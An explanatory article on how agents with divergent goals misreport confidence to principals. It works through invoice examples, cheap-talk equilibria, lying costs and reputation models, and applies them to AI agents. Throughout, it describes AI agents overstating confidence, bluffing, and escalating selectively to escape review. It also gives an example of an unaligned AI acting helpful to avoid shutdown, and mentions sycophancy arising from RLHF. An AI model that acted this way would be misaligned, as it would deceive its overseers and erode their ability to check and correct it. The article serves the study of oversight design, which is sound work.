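# Strategic misreporting of confidence by agents with divergent goals

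## What is strategic misreporting of confidence?

Strategic misreporting of confidence happens when an agent knows how likely it is to succeed but gives its principal a different impression to influence how closely the principal checks its work. The principal is the party the agent works for, and decides whether to review the work. The principal and agent might be a regulator and a bank, a firm and an employee, or a person and an AI system that writes software for them. Economists have modelled the general problem since the early 1980s as a branch of the theory of strategic communication.

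### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company (the principal) lets an agent, which could be a clerk or a piece of software, pay its suppliers. For each invoice, the agent knows its chance p of getting the payment right, but the principal does not. A wrong payment costs the principal 100. A review costs 10, mostly for the reviewer's time, and always prevents a wrong payment.

Without a review, the principal expects to lose 100 × (1 − p). A review costs 10 whatever p is, so the principal wants one whenever 100 × (1 − p) is more than 10, which means whenever p is below the review threshold of 0.9. For example, a review saves an expected 30 at p = 0.7, which is more than it costs, but only 5 at p = 0.95.

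DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the general version: the cutoff that minimises expected cost is 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost, provided the estimate of p is accurate. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, derive the same rule from a slightly different setup. A user can do a task worth r herself with effort e, or pay an agent a smaller fee c and risk failure. She should delegate when p is above 1 − (e − c)/r. If r is 100 and delegating saves her 10, the cutoff is again 0.9.

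The principal never sees p, so it has to rely on a confidence report. This can be a number, a phrase like "fairly sure", or the agent's choice to escalate, meaning to hand over a case before acting on it. An agent that pays an invoice without escalating is also reporting its confidence, though implicitly.

The usual standard for such reports is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated outcomes happen. An agent is calibrated if, of the payments it calls 80 percent safe, about 80 percent go through correctly. But an agent that calls every payment 80 percent safe, and is right about 80 percent of them, is perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing which ones to review. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points to research on metacognition that distinguishes between how confident someone sounds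 and whether they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

### The agent's own cutoff

The same arithmetic, applied to the agent's own losses, gives it a cutoff, a, above which it would rather act alone. Suppose the agent loses 25 from a wrong payment (through a reprimand or a lost bonus, say) and 10 from a review. Then a = 1 − 10/25 = 0.6. Below 0.6 both parties want a review, and above 0.9 neither does. Between the two cutoffs, the principal wants a review but the agent would rather go ahead. At p = 0.7, for example, the agent expects to lose 7.5 by going ahead and 10 by asking, while the principal expects to lose 30 if the agent goes ahead. The gap between the cutoffs, 0.3 here, measures the agent's bias.

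The cutoff can also be above 0.9. A clerk who dreads blame will send up far too many invoices, which wastes reviewers' time, but at least the principal sees the cases.

A low cutoff can have ordinary causes. The agent in Arghal and colleagues' model collects its fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not the task succeeds, so in a single round it gains nothing from review and a is 0. An AI system whose training favours user engagement is in a similar position. They note that this can happen without anyone designing it, because tuning on human feedback, a standard practice, can by itself produce manipulative and sycophantic behaviour. The agent may also dislike delay. If it is responsible for deadlines and someone else is responsible for wrong payments, a day spent waiting for a reviewer matters more to the agent than to the principal.

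The less common reason for misreporting is that the agent has a goal the principal would block if it knew. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives a small example in which an AI is either aligned with a human overseer or not, with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. The unaligned type gains 1 by being unhelpful and loses 1 by helping, but it also gains 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. If the human shuts down an unhelpful AI and leaves a helpful one running, the unaligned type gets 9 by helping and −9 by being unhelpful. Both types therefore help, so the human can't tell from the AI's help whether it is aligned.

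The principal may not know the agent's bias, *a*, either. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that classic principal-agent models assume a known bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems.

### Error, overstatement and selective escalation

Suppose the principal discovers that the agent has been paying invoices on its own at p = 0.7. There are at least three possible explanations, and they look alike from the outside.

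The agent may be honestly wrong about its chances. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent that overestimates its chances by a constant amount, but otherwise follows the right rule, behaves exactly as if its cutoff were lower by that amount. An honest agent that is 0.3 too optimistic and applies the 0.9 threshold will act alone whenever its true chance is 0.6 or more. A perfectly calibrated agent with a = 0.6 will do the same, so no one can tell the two apart from a record of which invoices each escalated.

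Honest error is also common, at least in machines. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and let each model either implement its prediction or escalate it. The model overestimated its accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 percent). This figure is indirect because they inferred the models' self-estimates from escalation rates instead of asking for them. They also told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This implicit cutoff ranged from 53 percent to over 100 percent. A cutoff above 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even when its prediction was certain to be correct.

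A missing instruction explains much of the behaviour behind GPT-5-mini's cutoff of 53 percent, so there is no need to assume a hidden motive such as a preference for autonomy. In the condition that produced this cutoff, nobody had told the models how bad an error was compared with a review, so there was no correct cutoff for them to depart from. When the researchers said that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and gave GPT-5-mini more room to reason, its share of correct decisions rose from 64.7 to 87.1 percent.

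Strategic overstatement differs from honest error because the agent knows its true probability of success, p, and reports a higher one. For example, it knows that p is 0.7 and reports 0.95. If the agent expects to fail, the overstatement is a bluff. To rule out honest error, Arghal and colleagues told a language model its true probability of success on each task. The model still claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

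Selective escalation is harder to catch because every number the agent states can be accurate. The agent escalates only the cases where review would do little harm to its own goals. For example, it might escalate twenty dull invoices, each marked "about 70 percent", and the reviewer might find that fourteen of the proposed payments were right, which is perfect calibration. But the agent might also have paid five other invoices without escalating them, each with the same 70 percent chance of being right, because it didn't want anyone to look into the supplier. A calibration check would miss these five because the agent never reported its confidence in them. Reviewing them would have cost 50 and prevented an expected loss of 150.

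The explanations call for different remedies. Better feedback helps an agent that is honestly mistaken, but it won't stop an agent that already knows p from misreporting it. It may even help that agent see which cases to withhold.

### Lying and deceiving

The agent with the five quiet invoices hasn't said anything untrue. The definitions in *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) mostly settle whether it is dishonest. A message is a lie if the speaker believes its accepted meaning is false, whatever its effect on the listener. A message can be true without being the whole truth if it fits the facts but also fits other possibilities. A message is deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than some other message the speaker could have sent.

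Suppose nine invoices in ten are routine, with p = 0.95, and the tenth is doubtful, with p = 0.5. The agent escalates half the doubtful invoices and pays all the others without comment. Even if the principal knows this habit exactly, it should put the chance that an unescalated invoice is doubtful at about 5 percent (0.05 divided by 0.95). For a doubtful invoice that the agent held back, the correct figure is 100 percent, which the principal would have known if the agent had escalated it. The agent therefore deceives the principal by staying silent, without making a false statement.

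Across all the invoices the principal hears nothing about, the average chance of success is about 0.93. That is above the threshold, so leaving them alone is the right policy on average, even though it is the wrong choice in each withheld case. This is why Sobel can hold that deception is compatible with a fully rational listener.

(If the principal has laid down a rule that everything under 0.9 must come up for review, silence arguably acquires an accepted meaning, and then paying a doubtful invoice is a lie as well. Without such a rule it is hard to say what the silence asserts.)

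A true statement can have the same effect. With this mix, the agent's overall success rate is 90.5 percent. Suppose it escalates nothing and attaches "about 90.5 percent of my payments are correct" to every invoice. The statement is true and calibrated, and the percentage is just high enough for the principal to approve every invoice, at an expected loss of 9.5 each. If the agent had pointed out the doubtful ones, the expected loss would have been 5.5 per invoice. Mirsky and colleagues make the general point that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true.

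Lies do not always deceive. If everyone knows that the agent adds 0.1 to all its estimates, the principal subtracts 0.1 and ends up with accurate beliefs. Sobel calls this puffery.

Ward and colleagues define an incentive to deceive only in terms of behaviour, which avoids assuming beliefs and intentions that software may not have. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to deceive an overseer about some fact if its best strategy changes what the overseer does, if that influence would disappear were the overseer able to see the fact, and if the overseer would then act differently. The quiet invoices fit this definition because a principal who could see p would have reviewed them.

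### Cheap talk and babbling

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, the message binds nobody and nobody can verify it. An agent's confidence report on a single invoice fits this definition. If the agent reports 95 percent confidence and the payment goes wrong, that proves very little, because one in twenty such payments should go wrong even if the agent's reports are accurate. But a long record of reports can be checked by comparing the agent's stated confidence with how often the payments went right.

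Cheap talk can be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer, Rayco, wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing only its own strategy, and their beliefs fit the strategies. If Sally instead prefers the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, so the claim carries no information. Rayco then ignores it and, starting from even odds that her ability is high, gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one.

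In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. This equilibrium always exists, even when the speaker and listener have the same interests, because a speaker who is ignored gains nothing by speaking carefully. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They add that real people seem to lie less than the theory suggests.

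The invoice agent with a = 0.6 falls between the two Sallys. Suppose it reports p honestly and the principal believes it, reviewing everything under 0.9. Then an agent at 0.7 prefers to escape review by saying 0.95, so full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the agent is babbling, meaning its reports carry no information, the principal relies on the average p. With an average of 0.8, it reviews every invoice, including the ones at 0.97 that neither party wanted reviewed, so the agent is harmed by its own lack of credibility. As Sobel observes, a principal that ignores the agent at least cannot be deceived by it. Outcomes between full honesty and babbling are possible, since vague reports can stay credible where exact ones can't, provided the bias is small.

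### Designs that take the report as sincere

Most work on when a machine should hand over control has not had to consider strategic misreporting. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to make calendar entries. It was to act by itself only when it judged that acting had a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) built software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group. These assistants chose when to pass a decision to a human by maximising the whole team's expected utility. In both cases the designers built the principal's costs into the software, so *a* equalled the principal's threshold by construction and it was reasonable to assume sincerity.

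Current designs keep the same form of rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating when the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost is over budget. Someone other than the agent can check the last two conditions. The first depends on an estimate, and an agent that supplies the estimate also controls whether that condition triggers escalation. In Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small language model passes its task to a stronger one partway through when its estimated chance of success drops too low. At the final step the cutoff is q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ the cost of handing over and L the cost of an error. With q = 1, γ = 10 and L = 100, the cutoff is again 0.9. Shaikh treats poor calibration as the main danger and does not consider motives for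 misreporting. However, the estimate in that design comes from a statistical model fitted to signals such as the small model's word-by-word uncertainty, not from asking the small model how sure it is.

Users already rely a good deal on agents to volunteer their doubts. According to an Anthropic summary reposted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, the coding agent Claude Code stops to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. About 20 percent of new users' sessions run with every action approved automatically, and the share passes 40 percent as users gain experience, though experienced users also interrupt more often. Anthropic calls stops that the agent initiates an important form of oversight, which is true as long as the agent stops at about the level of doubt where the user would want it to.

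## How much can a biased agent's confidence report convey?

A biased agent can often tell its principal something useful, but only in vague terms, and the size of the bias determines how vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) derives this relationship in a model that most later theory of cheap talk builds on. The simplest version of the model can be solved exactly with school algebra.

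### Two payoffs that nearly agree

Suppose for the moment that the principal has more choices than reviewing an invoice or leaving it alone. It sets a level of freedom, y, anywhere from 0 (someone checks every detail) to 1 (nobody checks anything). The agent knows its chance of success, p. The principal knows only that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It wants y to equal p, while the agent wants y to equal p + b, where b is the agent's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wanted:

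- principal's loss = (y − p)²
- agent's loss = (y − p − b)²

Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case. If b is 0.12, an agent at p = 0.5 wants a freedom setting of 0.62. It doesn't want unlimited freedom, perhaps because it shares the blame for failures, and it would prefer 0.5 to 0.9. Both sides want more freedom for an agent that is more likely to succeed, and this partial agreement makes communication possible.

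With squared losses, the principal's best response to any message is the average p of the cases in which the agent would send it.

### Why exact reports fail

If the principal takes reports at face value, an agent whose confidence is 0.5 reports 0.62. A principal that expects this subtracts 0.12, so the agent reports 0.74. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally, the job applicant in their example, can add back whatever discount the principal applies.

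A biased agent's report can still convey information, because a large enough exaggeration would leave the agent worse off than the truth. Suppose the principal believes exact reports, and the agent overstates its chance p by d. The response rises by d, but the agent wanted it to rise by only b, so the lie helps only if d is less than 2b. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in which p can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and b is 3/16. An agent at 0 that reports 1/4 misses its ideal response by 1/16, whereas the truth would miss it by 3/16, so it lies. If b were below 1/8, even the smallest lie would miss the ideal by more than the truth does, so the agent would tell the truth at all four values.

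If an agent can report any value of p, it can always find an exaggeration small enough to benefit from. The principal can avoid this only if it receives just a few coarse messages, spaced so widely that an agent moving up from one to the next would usually overstate its confidence by more than it wants.

### Intervals

Suppose the agent has two messages, "low" and "high", which at first mean below and above 0.5. The principal responds with the averages, 0.25 and 0.75. With b = 0.12, an agent whose confidence p is 0.45 wants the principal to respond with 0.57. That is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so the agent says "high". It does the same at every p above 0.38.

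Once the principal works this out, it takes "high" to mean 0.38 to 1 and responds with 0.69 to "high" and 0.19 to "low". The agent's dividing line then drops to 0.32. Further rounds of adjustment lower it to 0.29, then 0.275, until it settles at 0.26. "Low" now means 0 to 0.26 and "high" means 0.26 to 1, so the principal responds with 0.13 and 0.63. An agent at 0.26 wants 0.38, which is halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Agents below 0.26 prefer "low" and those above prefer "high", so this is an equilibrium.

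Every equilibrium of the model has this form. The agent's ideal response rises with p, so if it prefers the higher of two responses at one value of p, it also prefers it at every greater value. Each response therefore covers an unbroken interval. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired some errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.)

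The lengths of the intervals follow from the agent's indifference at each boundary. Let x, t and z be three neighbouring boundaries in rising order. The principal responds to the lower interval with (x + t)/2 and to the upper one with (t + z)/2. An agent at t is indifferent only if its ideal, t + b, is halfway between these responses:

t + b = (x + 2t + z)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

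z − t = (t − x) + 4b

So each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. L has to be positive, so N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). The largest N that satisfies this is

−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

For b = 0.12 the expression is about 1.6, so the agent can convey at most two intervals. A third wouldn't fit, because even if the lowest interval had almost no length, the other two would need lengths of 0.48 and 0.96. Once b reaches 0.25, only one interval fits, which is babbling.

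### What the vagueness costs

Within an interval of length w, the principal's squared error averages w²/12. Weighting each interval by its length and adding them up gives an expected loss of

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss from the unequal lengths that the bias forces. For b = 0.12 and N = 2, the terms are 0.0208 and 0.0144, for a total of about 0.035. The principal's loss under babbling would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so even a report with only two possible messages removes more than half of the loss.

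*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculated the first four rows of the table below as a benchmark for language models. The models revealed far more than these equilibria allow. The last row follows from the same formulas.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Principal's expected loss | Agent's expected loss | Agent's loss if the principal knew p |
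|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

The boundaries are closer together near the bottom of the scale, so an agent can be fairly precise about a poor chance of success but not about a good one. An agent that wants more freedom has little reason to make itself look worse, so its low reports are easier to believe. But a principal with a review threshold of 0.9 needs precision at the top. Even with a bias of 0.01, the highest message covers everything from 0.74 to 1. The bias would have to fall to roughly 0.001 before the top interval started at 0.9.

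The agent's expected loss is always the principal's expected loss plus b². In each interval the principal's response is correct on average, so the average response over all cases equals the average p, which is 0.5. The agent would like that average to be 0.5 + b, but no choice of words can change it. The agent therefore loses b² in any case, plus what the principal loses because the report is vague. For b = 0.12, the agent's expected loss is 0.0496, compared with 0.0144 if the principal knew p.

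A vague message can still serve the agent well in a single case. At p = 0.5, it wants 0.62 and gets 0.63. But at p = 0.95 it also gets 0.63, because the principal can't distinguish this case from cases with lower p that produce the same message. The agent would be better off on average, across all the cases it might face, if it could commit to telling the exact truth.

Equilibria with fewer intervals, or none, also exist. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the agent learns p, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. There is also a reason to expect that equilibrium. Under babbling with b = 0.12, an agent at p = 0 gets a response of 0.5 when it wants 0.12. It would rather reveal that p = 0 and get 0, and the claim is believable because an agent with this bias doesn't exaggerate downwards. With two intervals it gets 0.13, which it prefers to 0, so it has no reason to reveal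 p. Wolitzky describes how Chen, Kartik and Sobel turned this idea into a formal test. In the uniform-quadratic case, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

### When the only choice is whether to review

The principal in the invoice example has only two responses, and it wants a review whenever p is below 0.9. The agent prefers to act alone whenever p is above its own cutoff, a.

However many messages the agent has, they now work as only two. When p is at least a, the agent sends whichever message is most likely to avoid a review, whether that is "95 percent" or "very sure", so the principal learns only that p is at least a. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its average above a is (1 + a)/2. The principal accepts the message only if this average is at least 0.9, so a must be at least 0.8.

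Suppose first that a review costs the agent 15 and a wrong payment costs it 100, so a is 0.85. When this agent says it is confident, its average chance of success is 0.925, so the principal does not review those invoices. The principal's expected cost is then 9.625 per invoice. It would be 10 if the principal reviewed every invoice and 9.5 if the principal knew p exactly, so the principal gets three-quarters of the possible saving by using the report.

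With a = 0.6, as in the first section, the average above the cutoff is only 0.8, so the principal reviews every invoice, at a cost to the agent of 10 each. If the principal knew p, the agent's expected cost would be 9.125, so the agent's willingness to overstate leaves it worse off than honesty would.

An agent that never wants a review has a = 0, and its claim of confidence carries no information. Wolitzky lists this among the cases in which every equilibrium is uninformative. The same thing happens in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), where every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate more, so free messages can't separate the trustworthy senders from the rest.

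The agent's cost of a review divided by its cost of an error is 1 − a, and the same ratio for the principal is 0.1. Requiring a to be at least 0.8 therefore means that the agent's ratio can be at most twice the principal's. It is 1.5 times the principal's in the first case and 4 times in the second. If a wrong payment instead cost the principal 1,000 while the agent faced the same reprimand, the principal's ratio would fall to 0.01, and the agent with a = 0.85 would lose its credibility too. So if the agent's losses don't grow along with the principal's, its reports stop being credible when errors cost the principal the most.

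These figures depend on how p is distributed. In the first section, most invoices were routine and the average p was already above 0.9, so the agent could hide the doubtful ones just by staying silent.

### Can exaggeration ever pay?

When the principal can choose any level of freedom and understands the agent's incentives, the agent can't gain on average by exaggerating. The two-response case is a partial exception. The agent with a = 0.85 has an expected cost of 13.875 per invoice, slightly less than the 14 it would have had if the principal had known p and reviewed everything below 0.9. The agent escapes review on invoices with p between 0.85 and 0.9, and the principal accepts this because reviewing every invoice would cost more.

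Kevin Smith of Stanford University says in his lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that senders can distort a receiver's actions only when those actions are constrained. A principal with a continuous range of responses can respond to a slight exaggeration by giving the agent slightly less freedom. A principal that can only accept or reject must either accept the exaggeration or lose the useful information in the report. In Smith's example, the receiver's threshold is 0.5, and the report stays informative for any sender that doesn't always want the same response. The invoice principal's threshold of 0.9 leaves much less room for bias.

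So the agent's gain is small, and it disappears entirely once the bias is too large for the principal to tolerate.

### What the pessimistic result assumes

The calculations assume that the principal knows the bias. Suppose instead that a is probably 0.85 but has a one-in-ten chance of being 0.6. An agent with the lower cutoff claims confidence far more often, so it accounts for a disproportionate share of the confident reports. The average p behind those reports falls just below 0.9, and the principal goes back to reviewing everything, even though it would have believed an agent it knew to have a = 0.85.

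They also assume a single meeting, with no verification afterwards. An agent that expects to report again may want to protect its reputation, and a principal with a long record of reports can check their accuracy. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024), the receiver compares many probability forecasts with what happened, without needing a theory of the sender's strategy. This check rules out some ways of lying, but the paper also cites Foster and Vohra's result that even an expert who knows nothing can produce calibrated forecasts.

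Neither side can make binding promises in the model. A principal that could commit in advance to how it will respond would have more options, including fixed limits on what the agent may do alone. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found in *Noisy Talk* that a little random error in transmitting the agent's reports makes better outcomes possible for almost every bias in the uniform-quadratic case, though few principals would think of adding such error deliberately.

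The assumption that looks least realistic is that lying is free.

### When lying has a cost

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) keeps the rest of the uniform-quadratic case but adds a cost for false claims. An agent with confidence p that claims m incurs a cost of k(m − p)², where k scales the cost. This cost might be a penalty after a random audit, the work needed to falsify evidence, or a dislike of lying. It is unclear whether software dislikes lying, but the other two costs can apply to it.

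However large k is, the agent almost always overstates p. The principal expects this and discounts every claim, so it would underestimate p if the agent told the truth. But larger lies now carry larger penalties, so an agent with p = 0.3 no longer gains by making the claim it would make at p = 0.5. Different values of p therefore lead to different claims, and the principal can infer p from the claim. This fails near the top of the scale, where the agent has no higher claims left to make.

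Take b = 0.12 again, with k = 0.25. In the simplest equilibrium, Kartik's formulas imply roughly these claims:

| True chance p | Chance the agent claims | What the principal learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | p is 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | p is 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | p is 0.5 |
| 0.56 or more | 1 | p is at least 0.56 |

The principal's expected loss falls from 0.035 to about 0.007, while the agent's falls only from 0.050 to about 0.044. About half of the agent's remaining loss comes from exaggerations that mislead nobody.

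Lying costs can also make reports informative when cheap talk would be useless. Without them, reports convey nothing once the agent's bias, b, reaches 0.25. Kartik shows that if lying has a cost of intensity k, reports convey something as long as b is less than k + 0.25, and the agent's claims approach the truth as k grows very large. Even a tiny cost can matter if it differs between senders. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, an arbitrarily small difference restores some of the information.

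The same remedy works for the invoices. Suppose the agent with a = 0.6 has to state whether its chance p is at least 0.9, and there is a fixed penalty for a false "yes". If the penalty is 5, half the cost of a review, the agent says "yes" only when p is above 0.8, which is just enough for the principal to believe it. If the penalty is 7.5, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the agent's report is completely honest.

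How much this helps in practice depends on the size of the lying cost, which the theory can't determine. Kartik cites experiments in which people were averse to lying and others in which they revealed more than cheap-talk theory predicts, and both findings are consistent with a positive k.

Selective escalation is also a problem because an agent that pays a doubtful invoice without escalating it makes no false statement and so avoids the cost of lying. Kartik extends the model to agents that can withhold information at no cost, and finds that the results still hold if the principal responds to silence as if p were as low as possible. For the invoices, this would mean requiring a stated confidence for every payment and reviewing any payment that arrived without one.

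## Does the wish to stay trusted keep an agent honest?

An agent that hopes for more work has a reason to protect its principal's trust that it would lack in a single meeting. In the models, this concern for reputation limits how often a dishonest agent bluffs but does not make it honest, and it can lead an honest agent to misreport.

### Honest and dishonest agents in one pool

Suppose the company uses many agents to pay its invoices and can't tell which are honest. A share h of them claim to be confident only when p is at least 0.9, and the rest always claim to be confident. As before, p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

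An honest agent claims confidence on one invoice in ten, and its average chance of success on those is 0.95. A dishonest agent claims it on every invoice, with an average chance of 0.5. Across the whole pool, the average chance of success behind a confident claim is

(0.1h × 0.95 + (1 − h) × 0.5) / (0.1h + 1 − h)

The principal accepts the claim only if this average is at least 0.9, so h must be at least 80/81, or about 98.8 percent. The threshold is this high because a dishonest agent claims confidence ten times as often as an honest one. Even if only one agent in 81 is dishonest, one in nine confident claims comes from a dishonest agent.

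Dishonest agents gain from this mixing because the principal would review all their invoices if it could identify them. When enough agents are honest, the dishonest ones escape review entirely, and their payments cost the principal an average of 50 each, five times the cost of a review. At h = 0.99, the principal's average cost is 9.905 per invoice, compared with 10 for reviewing everything and 9.5 if every agent were honest. The dishonest 1 percent therefore eliminate about four-fifths of the savings that honest reports could have produced. If fewer than 98.8 percent of agents are honest, the principal goes back to reviewing everything, and the honest agents have to wait for reviews of invoices they could safely have paid.

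The required share of honest agents is lower when the dishonest ones are less extreme. For example, 89 percent is enough if the dishonest agents claim confidence only when p is above 0.6.

### What one payment reveals

A principal that keeps records can learn which kind of agent it has. Suppose it starts out 99 percent sure that an agent is honest, and thinks a dishonest one would claim confidence every time. A claim of confidence alone lowers the principal's trust to about 91 percent, because dishonest agents make the claim much more often. If the payment then goes wrong, trust drops to about 50 percent. If the payment goes through, trust recovers only to 95 percent, still too low for the principal to believe the next claim.

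The principal's trust has to start at about 99.8 percent to survive a successful payment and about 99.99 percent to survive a failed one.

The dishonest agents in that example look easy to detect only because they are so crude. An agent that bluffs occasionally produces a record much closer to an honest one. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, study insiders who make announcements about an asset and profit if the price moves the wrong way. Because even an insider's information is imperfect, a false announcement can pass for an honest mistake, and the insider can mislead the market repeatedly without the public ever being certain. They conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary where truthfulness is hard to verify.

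### The Confidence Game

How often would a dishonest agent choose to bluff if it cared about its reputation? Arghal and colleagues work this out in a model they call the Confidence Game. A user, who is the principal here, has one task in each of two rounds. The numbers below are the ones they use in their experiment:

- A completed task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it herself costs 0.5 in effort and always works. Delegating it costs a fee of 0.1 and may fail, so she wants to delegate when the chance of success is above 0.6.
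- Each task is either easy for the agent, with a 0.85 chance of success, or hard, with a 0.15 chance. An able agent finds 80 percent of tasks easy and a less able one 20 percent.
- The agent sees which kind of task it has and reports "high" or "low". An honest agent always reports the truth. A strategic one sends whichever report will earn it more in fees over the two rounds.
- The agent collects its fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails.
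- The user sees how the agent would have done only if she delegates.

The principal is unsure about both the agent's honesty and its ability, and a single report can raise her estimate of one while lowering her estimate of the other. A report of low confidence suggests honesty, since a strategic agent would probably have bluffed. It also suggests low ability, because less able agents get more hard tasks.

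(The last rule fits a user who takes the task back better than it fits the invoice reviewer, who can see whether the payment the agent proposed was right.)

### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose the user expects every agent to report honestly. She then takes a high report to mean that the task is easy, so she delegates it. If the agent fails, she attributes this to the 15 percent failure rate of easy tasks, and her opinion of the agent doesn't change. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report "high" and collect the fee without losing her trust.

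A truthful "low" wouldn't help the agent later either. If the user already expects honesty, a low report can't strengthen her belief that the agent is honest. She learns only that the task was hard, which makes the agent look less able. The second round is the last, so the agent has no reputation left to protect and bluffs then too. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium in either round.

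In the earlier argument about exact reports, honesty failed because the principal would act on any exaggeration. It still fails when the agent has a reputation to lose, because a user who expects honesty has no reason to penalise a failure.

### How much the agent bluffs

The restraint that reputation provides depends on what the user would conclude after a bluff. Arghal and colleagues answer this by first supposing that strategic agents report "high" every time. They then divide the agents a user would trust into three groups:

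- A robust reputation survives even a failure.
- A fragile reputation survives a success but not a failure.
- An exposed reputation survives neither, like that of the invoice agent the principal was 99 percent sure of.

With the numbers above and even odds that the agent is able, the user trusts a high report if she thinks the agent is at least 44 percent likely to be honest. The agent's reputation is fragile between 44 and 88 percent and robust above 88 percent. It can be exposed only when the user is nearly certain that the agent is not able.

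The agent's patience matters as well. The model uses δ for the weight the agent puts on the present fee and 1 − δ for the weight on the next one, so a high δ means an impatient agent. (Economists more often use δ for the weight on the future, which would reverse the meaning.)

An agent with a robust reputation bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is, because it loses nothing by failing. With a fragile reputation, a bluff earns one fee now but loses the next one if the agent fails, which happens on 85 percent of hard tasks. If the agent gives the present fee a weight of δ and the next fee a weight of 1 − δ, bluffing every time is worthwhile when δ is more than 0.85 × (1 − δ), or above about 0.46. Arghal and colleagues call this cutoff the myopia threshold. With an exposed reputation, a bluff always loses the next fee, so the cutoff is 0.5.

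A patient agent with a fragile reputation bluffs on some hard tasks and admits that others are hard. If it bluffed on every hard task, it would lose too much when it failed. But if it never bluffed, the user would again read failures as bad luck, and the agent could bluff without losing anything. The table gives the rates that the model's formulas imply when the odds of ability are even and δ is below 0.46.

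| User's belief that the agent is honest | Reputation | Share of hard tasks on which a strategic agent bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | not trusted | the report makes no difference |
| 50% | fragile | 65% |
| 70% | fragile | 33% |
| 80% | fragile | 55% |
| 85% | fragile | 77% |
| 90% | robust | 100% |

When the user's trust is about 67 percent or higher, the agent bluffs more as her trust grows. A trusting user readily blames a failure on bad luck, so the agent can bluff at a high rate before she starts to read one failure as a sign of dishonesty. It bluffs right up to that rate. Arghal and colleagues prove that in this range the rate of bluffing also rises with her belief in the agent's ability.

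Below 67 percent the pattern reverses. Admitting that a task is hard makes the agent look less able, so a low report wins trust in the next round only if it is also strong evidence of honesty, which requires strategic agents to send it rarely. The fewer honest agents the user thinks there are, the less often strategic agents can send a low report, and the more they bluff.

The promise of more work brings bluffing down from 100 percent when δ falls below the threshold, but making that work still more important to the agent reduces bluffing no further. An agent with δ = 0.05, which cares almost entirely about the next round, bluffs exactly as often as one with δ = 0.25. The user, however, forgives the more patient agent more often. At a belief of 70 percent or more, she forgives a failure about 61 percent of the time if δ is 0.25, and 94 percent of the time if δ is 0.05. This is because each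 side's behaviour has to leave the other undecided. The agent has to bluff at a rate that leaves the user unsure whether to trust it after a failure, and that rate doesn't depend on its patience. The user has to forgive often enough to leave the agent unsure whether to bluff, and a more patient agent would stop bluffing if she didn't forgive it more often.

### When the agent hides an easy task

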